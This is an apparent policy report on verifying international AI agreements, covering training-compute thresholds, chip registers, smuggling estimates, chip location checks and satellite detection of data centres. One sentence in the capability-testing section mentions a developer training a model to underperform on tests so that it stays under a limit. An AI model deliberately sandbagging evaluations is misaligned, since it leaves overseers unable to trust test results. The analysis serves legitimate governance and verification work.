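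The government could still have trained a model at site B, so it must also claim that it has no AI chips beyond those on its list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore treats locating chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate tasks. Both of the government's claims are negative, which makes them harder to prove. A developer can prove that a run took place by handing over its records, but to prove that no other run took place, it has to account for every chip in every hour.

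### What a rule can count

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Harack and colleagues note that states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. But a list of chips shows only a country's computing capacity, not how the country uses it, and a government can leave chips off the list. Governments may still accept this kind of report first, much as Argentine factory owners were more willing to report that a factory existed than how much it produced.

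Large training runs need chips that can exchange data quickly with thousands of others. Some rules therefore apply to clusters of connected chips whose combined speed, measured in FLOP per second, exceeds a limit. Such a rule covers sites that could finish a large run quickly and exempts a university with a few dozen chips. It misses a developer who trains for longer on a smaller cluster, or who links several clusters that are each below the limit.

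A limit on training FLOP applies to the training run itself. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for it. More training compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate the amount before a run starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers the burden. However, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only loosely linked to danger, since some very large models may be harmless and some small specialised ones may be dangerous.

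Model capability is closer to what governments fear, but it is much harder to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that scores can depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and on how much compute the testers allow it. A developer that wants to stay under a limit could also train its model to do badly on the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, accepts in its *Summary* (2026) that evaluating the most advanced models "remains a difficult problem".

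Timing is a bigger obstacle if the aim is to stop dangerous models from existing, because testers need a finished model. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) argues that once a model exists, a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The leading freely downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A capability rule can therefore govern who may release or use a model, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on training one.

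Rules can also cover what developers do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that the United States specify when automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, would pose severe risks. Companies past that point would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Counting chips would not reveal automated research, which can run on the same chips as customer service. The evidence is in internal files and employees' memories, so other governments would depend heavily on the company's own account. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests an indicator visible from outside, a sharp acceleration in AI progress, but outsiders would see it only after it had happened and could not be sure that automated research had caused it.

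### Calculating the size of a training run

To calculate the size of a run from the hardware, multiply four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. 100,000 H100s take about 29 days. The European Union's method uses the same inputs, according to Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act*.

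Inspectors can count chips and days, but utilisation figures come from the developer's own logs. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer uses 10,000 H100s for 100 days on one run. At 40% utilisation, the run uses 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the limit, but if the developer reports 10%, the calculated total is 8.6 × 10²⁴, just under it. Negotiators could avoid relying on the reported figure by writing a fixed utilisation into the agreement, or by limiting chip-hours instead. They would also have to specify the numerical precision, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

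A second estimate comes from the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the developer says that the 100-day run produced a model with 100 billion parameters from 10 trillion tokens, training that model should have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If chip records show 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 3 × 10²⁵ is unexplained. The difference might come from failed attempts and experiments, or from a second, secret model. Inspectors can use the gap to decide where to ask questions, as they do with a material balance at a nuclear plant. The method works less well for unusual designs. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for a standard method.

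### Thresholds in law and in proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until his successor revoked it. California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) uses the same figure. Heim and Koessler report that an early draft of a Chinese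 AI law also listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI", so the idea is familiar in China too.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of them, all from 2025, specify thresholds: the MIRI draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table compares these four with the laws. The times in it assume 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

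| Law or proposal | What applies above the threshold | Training run (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 7 hours | – |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ | 29 days | – |
| California SB 53 | Transparency duties | 10²⁶ | 290 days | – |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to government | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
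| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 10²² | 42 minutes | 16 H100s |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 3 days | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | 10²⁵ | 29 days | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
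| Aguirre | Ban | 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The strictest proposal would ban training runs that use a tenth of the compute that triggers extra duties in Europe. The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and no measurement can settle which is right. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of compute.

Limits on training runs also interact with limits on clusters. Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, the largest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach the run limit, so in practice the cluster limit is what restricts training. In the MIRI draft, a cluster of 16 H100s is too small to require monitoring. It would need almost five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold for monitoring runs in 18 days.

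### The case against compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Her main concern is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Better algorithms are one cause of that change, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times, based on three sources published between 2024 and 2026. Suppose the rate is 3 and an agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with that much compute are dangerous. After one year, a developer can legally build an equally capable model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and after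 three years with 3.7 × 10²³. A run that used to occupy 10,000 H100s for a month would then need about 370. At 6 times a year, 46 would be enough after three years. At 60 times a year, a single H100 could do it in a day and a half, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could sustain the highest rate for that long.

A single yearly rate may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new training methods and finds that the gains depend heavily on run size. An earlier estimate put the improvement at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper suggests that it could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the measured gain at 2023 scale came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If small runs gain less, a fixed threshold erodes more slowly than the headline rates imply. But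 an H100 can finish a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in under half a minute, so these results are weak evidence about runs of 10²³ FLOP.

Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants reports on the few most advanced models each year, the threshold can rise as the largest models grow. If states want to prevent a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

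Developers also spend compute after pre-training, the long first run on bulk data. Heim and Koessler would leave this post-training compute out of the count because it usually added only about 1% to the total, but they acknowledge that improvements at this stage can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The case for leaving it out has weakened since then, because developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and adjusts to its scores. The AI Act's preamble suggests counting all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, and the MIRI draft has a separate limit for post-training.

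Firms that modify someone else's model raise a similar problem. In Europe, such a firm generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. This threshold rises with the original compute, so a firm could use almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without crossing it.

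A finished model can perform better if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the European, American and British threshold regimes impose no duties on inference. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a developer might match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train with one that took 10²⁴, by using more compute each time the model runs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, caution that the exchange rate between training and inference in their own example could vary by task. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That helps an agreement that counts chips but not one that counts only training runs. Rules on inference would be hard to enforce against governments in any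 case, since Ansari rated none of the 20 methods he assessed as adequate against a highly capable state.

A developer can also spread a run over several sites. For example, someone could link 100 rooms with 15 H100s each, keeping every room just below the MIRI draft's limit for clusters. If the connections between rooms didn't slow training, the 1,500 chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days. In practice slow connections would make it take longer, but Harack and colleagues think it prudent to assume that the slowdown will be small. Barnett suggests lowering the limit or capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that such a run creates, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

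Rules about AI chips leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers and the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude both from their analysis, but note that training methods that need less data exchange could make consumer hardware relevant. For now, specialised chips are so much better at AI work that leaving out the rest makes little difference. Barnett concedes that controlling compute would probably no longer work if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, a case to which nobody has a convincing answer.

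### Keeping a threshold useful

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms and argue for a more limited use of the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos say that laws include them mainly because they let regulators identify potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly. Heim and Koessler recommend them as a first filter. A developer would notify the authorities if a planned training run exceeded the threshold, and later tests of the model's abilities would determine which safeguards it needs. In an international agreement, the first step could be a short declaration to the secretariat, while the tests would require an expert body that both sides trust. The filter would still miss any dangerous model below the threshold, so states should set the reporting threshold well below the level at which they expect danger. This is practical because reporting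 takes little effort, whereas a ban set at the same level would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

The parties will have to revise whatever number they choose. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree even on rules of procedure at their 2025 meeting, so a threshold that changes only by consensus would probably never change. If the purpose is to prevent a particular ability, negotiators could instead write an annual cut into the agreement, say to a third of the previous year's figure, which takes effect unless the parties vote to stop it. Each cut would bring in more developers and smaller sites, which are harder for outsiders to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working the *enforcement breaking point*. Negotiators who adopt a falling threshold should estimate that point before they sign, since they can then calculate the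 year the threshold will reach it.

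## Counting AI chips and tracking where they go

To check compliance with a limit on clusters or training runs, inspectors need a list of the chips that could be used to break it. Nobody has such a list today. But a few companies make almost all of the world's AI chips, and at most steps between the factory and the data centre, some firm already records what it shipped and to whom. A chip register would combine those records, as Sweden's first census combined parish records.

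### From the factory to the rack

*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, traces nearly the whole supply to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the chips, and TSMC makes them on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that each chip needs, and ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

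Four companies could therefore report on almost everything up to this point. TSMC knows how many packages it finished and for which customer, and the memory makers know how many units they supplied. Some of this reporting already exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that American rules require certain chip factories to file quarterly reports about some of their design customers. The reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

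Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to large customers. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or through a few big distributors to small, scattered resellers. Exporters file shipment details with the US government before the chips leave the country, and the data centre that receives them keeps delivery logs. Each of these firms could report on the next owner, but resellers are less neutral than Danish employers because a reseller that asks too many questions loses the sale.

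American law gives chip designers and server builders little reason to track chips that are later resold. They are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out, but these rules do little to encourage tracking through later sales. The best place to start counting is therefore packaging, where few firms are involved and nobody has yet had a chance to resell the chips.

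Chinese production weakens this plan. Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei has them made through a separate supply chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. The records are held in China by firms that answer to the Chinese government. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure is opaque. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, says the question is unanswered and sets out to estimate the total in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working back from what China's AI models need.

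A count that misses 6% of chips is still useful, but TSMC's records will cover less of the total if the Chinese share grows. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the time states have to build controls on a concentrated industry as a narrowing window. In an agreement that includes China, Chinese factories would have to report on the same terms as TSMC, and inspectors would need a way to verify the factories' output.

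### The best present count

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half of that total but over 66% of the computing capacity, because they are more powerful than most.

These figures are estimates of sales, because chip companies don't consistently publish how many units they sell. Epoch AI works from revenue, prices, analysts' reports and the news. It puts Nvidia's revenue from computing products at $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025. At an assumed average price of $35,000, that is 3.2 million chips, and at $30,000 it is 3.7 million. Epoch AI refines this estimate by dividing each quarter's revenue among chip types. It also compares the memory, packaging and wafers that its totals would require with industry estimates of supply, according to its *AI chip components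 documentation*.

In most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon, which mostly uses its own chips. The count leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

It is harder to say who has the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides them among the largest American technology and cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, and puts a "significant minority" under "Other". It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, own very little in these figures. It does not cover smuggled chips or show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United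 States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself.

Fast growth makes it easier to start a census late. The capacity that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, about 60% of the world's capacity at any moment will be less than a year old, and 84% less than two years old. A register that recorded only new chips would cover most of the world's capacity within two years. It would still miss the 20 million older chips unless their owners registered them, and a small fraction of those chips would be enough for many forbidden training runs.

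### What smuggling shows about existing records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling gives some idea of how well sales records show where chips end up when people can profit from diverting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

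Epoch AI reached this figure by making two estimates. The first began with twelve publicly alleged cases of diversion, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate was based on resale within China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have been able to talk to dealers. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by their likely sales gave about 700,000. The similarity of the results is reassuring, but the estimates don't independently confirm each other because some of the same chips are probably counted in both.

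Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators find a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know about 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged capacity. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the conspirators allegedly set up dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to see, and one defendant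 posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 chips went to China. The twelve cases also include much smaller ones, such as a college student with six chips.

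### How a chip register would work

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. An international register would need five kinds of information.

The first is identity. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and builds in a secret cryptographic key, as it already does with advanced chips. A smuggler can move a sticker from one chip to another, but would have to break into the hardware to copy the key. The register would hold the serial number, the chip model and the means to check the key.

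The register should also record the chips' owner and location. The company that owns the chips may not be the one that controls the building. Outside investors sometimes share ownership of a data centre's chips, and the operator may rent the chips out. The register should name both the legal owner and whoever controls the building, since inspectors need the latter to let them in.

A chip transfer could take effect only when the buyer and seller have filed matching reports, and the seller would remain responsible for the chip until then. Unlike current American law, this would give resellers a strong reason to make sure their customers exist.

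The easiest way for an owner to cheat is to sell a working chip and report it as broken. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, so an owner who wrote off 3,000 would have to explain the difference. The study covered few chips, so its rate is only a rough guide. A firmer rule would keep every chip on the register until the owner hands it in or destroys it in front of an auditor.

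Inspectors can use these entries to draw up a material balance for each site, as they do at nuclear plants. They would subtract chips that have been retired or shipped out. Nvidia did roughly this at Megaspeed.

### Checking that the chips are there

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could begin using within about a year. They rated each method on its effectiveness, the access it requires and how established it is. They considered cost when choosing the methods but did not rate it, so the table's last column draws on their descriptions. The ratings are their own judgement, not test results.

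| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | In use already? | Cost or burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents for a sample of chips | Low | Not invasive | In similar form | Software could do much of the work |
| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Yes | High, mainly for staff |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | In similar form | Lower than a visit |
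| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | In similar form | Lower than a visit |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | No | Secure storage and trained staff near the sites |
| Location check from signal delay | High | Not invasive | No | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year |

Inspectors compare serial numbers with the register. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise them to confirm the identity of everyone who shows them round, look for signs of tampering on labels and check that the equipment runs. The strongest check is to switch on a chip and have it answer a cryptographic challenge, which a dummy server cannot do.

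Video costs less, but software can now generate convincing live footage of a data centre. Auditors can make such fakery harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. They can also use cameras that digitally sign their footage and are placed in view of one another.

With a return request, the owner sends chips to the authority instead of hosting a visit. The authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, which under the American proposal would usually be an embassy or consulate. Staff examine the chips and send them back, and the authority could lend replacements in the meantime. The disruption should be small, because data centres already swap out failed chips. A smuggler could still meet the deadline by flying a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore within a day. But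 they would have to pull the right chip out of a working cluster and get it across a border each time, and a single failure would bring an inspection.

The cheapest way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer in 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 200 km each way. Shenzhen is some 2,600 km away, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because it may have been delayed by other traffic or taken an indirect route.

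A cheater can slow a chip's replies to make its location vague. If the authority judges distance from typical internet delays, a fast private line can also make a chip seem closer than it is. A cheater could also take over one of the servers. A more serious attack is to extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would then reply correctly and on time. MIRI warns that present chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, so the "high" rating in the table is probably too generous where the suspect is a major government. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

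Inspectors could keep a physical count valid for longer by using tamper-evident seals, as the IAEA does. After counting the chips in a server, they would close it with a numbered seal that nobody can remove without leaving traces. On the next visit, they could check the seal instead of every chip. Ansari considers tamper evidence a better standard for AI hardware than making it impossible to open, which nobody can promise against a state. But at the replacement rate above, staff doing repairs in a data centre with 100,000 chips would break more than one seal a day, so they would need a procedure for recording each repair on camera.

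Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Signal-delay measurements could cover every running chip continuously, and a chip that stopped replying or seemed to be in the wrong place would prompt a video check or a visit.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is missing, a randomly chosen chip is in place with probability 1 − *f*, and inspectors who make *n* random checks will find every chip in place with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this probability has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*f* checks. Inspectors therefore need about 300 checks if 1% of chips are missing, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are missing.

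The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of the register, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for a hundred thousand. If a register had listed all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips at the company's sites, seven random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Small diversions are much harder to find. A thousand H100s could train the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier in almost six months. If they went missing from a world register of 20 million chips, they would be 0.005% of the total, and inspectors would need about 60,000 checks to detect the loss. Sampling each owner separately would take just as many. With 200 owners of 100,000 chips each, a thousand missing chips would be 1% of one owner's stock, but inspectors who didn't know which owner to suspect would need 300 checks at all 200. They can do fewer checks only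 by concentrating on likely culprits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting return requests in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

These calculations assume that a check always gives the right answer. If dummy servers fool inspectors half the time, the inspectors need twice as many checks. Clerical errors can also cause false alarms. If clerks have entered the wrong location for 0.5% of chips, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one chip missing from its recorded location, even if nobody has cheated. An agreement would need trial counts to establish a normal error rate before inspectors could draw conclusions from one missing chip.

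Inspectors who sample chips from a register cannot find a chip that was never entered in it. They can partly make up for this by also picking chips in the data centre and looking them up in the register. This works only at sites they know about, so they need other methods to find undeclared sites.

The register's managers can also compare the register with the supply of components. Suppose each chip needs eight units of memory and the register gained 5 million chips this year, which would have used 40 million units. If the memory makers report shipping 42 million, the other 2 million could have gone into 250,000 unregistered chips, but they could also be in warehouses or have failed during packaging. This comparison would reveal industrial-scale secret production but not the loss of a few thousand chips.

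### American legislation and Nvidia's software

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced AI chips, using whatever techniques are feasible when the bill becomes law. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

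By November the Senate had put it into the annual defence bill with two other proposals, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other, the Match Act, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration had not then endorsed any of the three. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

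In May, the Senate also passed a bill to pay informants. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people whose information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30% of the fines. This could help where sampling is weak, because an employee who saw a few hundred chips being smuggled out could tell inspectors where to look.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes it as opt-in, so smugglers can leave it off unless a law or a sales contract requires it.

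Even a compulsory version would fall well short of what an international agreement needs. The Chip Security Act covers exports, but almost three-quarters of the computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. China would be unlikely to accept a register that tracked its own chips but left out most of those in the United States. The Match Act could also make Chinese production harder to count. Foreign companies that supply machines to Chinese factories probably have a fair idea of what those factories can make, and a ban on sales would gradually deprive them of that knowledge.

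### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued on the company's blog that a built-in back door or remote off switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Supporters of location checks can fairly answer that the checks require neither. The chip only has to sign a short message, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend keeping this function largely separate from the rest of the chip. But the check still depends on a firmware update, and customers can't easily tell what else the update contains, so the manufacturer would have to let outside experts inspect the code.

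The company also has commercial reasons to resist. In 2025 it successfully lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which was unrelated to back doors and would have given American buyers priority for its chips. It is now building location software, which suggests that it objects less to locating chips than to being forced to do it.

China has raised the security objection as a buyer of chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to calls in Washington for tracking. The concern is reasonable. If the tracking servers belong to an American company, the United States could learn where China keeps its computing power, and a complete list of data centres could be used to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

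Using joint or neutral servers and applying the same checks to American chips would each answer part of this objection. States could also rely on visits and seals, which require letting inspectors in but no changes to the chips. These measures don't give China a reason to cooperate as long as the checks are meant to keep chips out of the country.

Legal sales might make chips in China easier to track. A US rule of January 2026 allows exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, with a licence required for each case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Nvidia said in its most recent earnings call that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences. If sales resumed, the United States could make registration and random checks a condition of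 each licence, and Chinese buyers would risk losing their lawful supply if chips went missing.

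## Looking for undeclared data centres

Inspectors could confirm every entry in a chip register and still miss a banned training run in an undeclared building. Nuclear accounting had the same weakness in Iraq before 1991. A register's reliability therefore depends on the search for undeclared chips and data centres.

### The job most likely to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone who has enough chips to break an agreement must be under its controls. Authorities therefore have to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on chips already under monitoring.

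As compute thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips will probably fail before other kinds of verification do. Inspectors in a monitored building watch each chip, and if they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator can cut the power. New chips come from a handful of factories, and states could halt production at any factory they cannot track. A lower threshold makes both jobs more expensive but not impossible. But it also means searching for smaller hidden sites, which are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings of that size.

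Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility. They accept that legal and commercial obstacles may cause trouble sooner than technical ones, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That omission matters most for halting production, since someone would have to confirm that a Chinese factory had stopped.

If a register captures every new chip, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. But those older chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the compute a job requires falls by two-thirds each year, one that takes a 10-megawatt (MW) site a month today would need only 1.1 MW of the same chips to finish in a month two years later. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements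 About AI Development*. A site that could still get new chips would need only 0.4 MW after two years.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its survey of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can sometimes also tell from the images whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* classes one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, as operational partly because moving fans left coloured smears in the image.

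Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Power is only a loose guide to compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The same power would support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s at the ratio Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives for Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking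 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellites cannot see chips but defends using the images to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

The table shows how the visible signs fade as sites get smaller, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The training times assume 40% utilisation.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
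|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A 1 MW site lacks this visible sign, but in about a month it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs.

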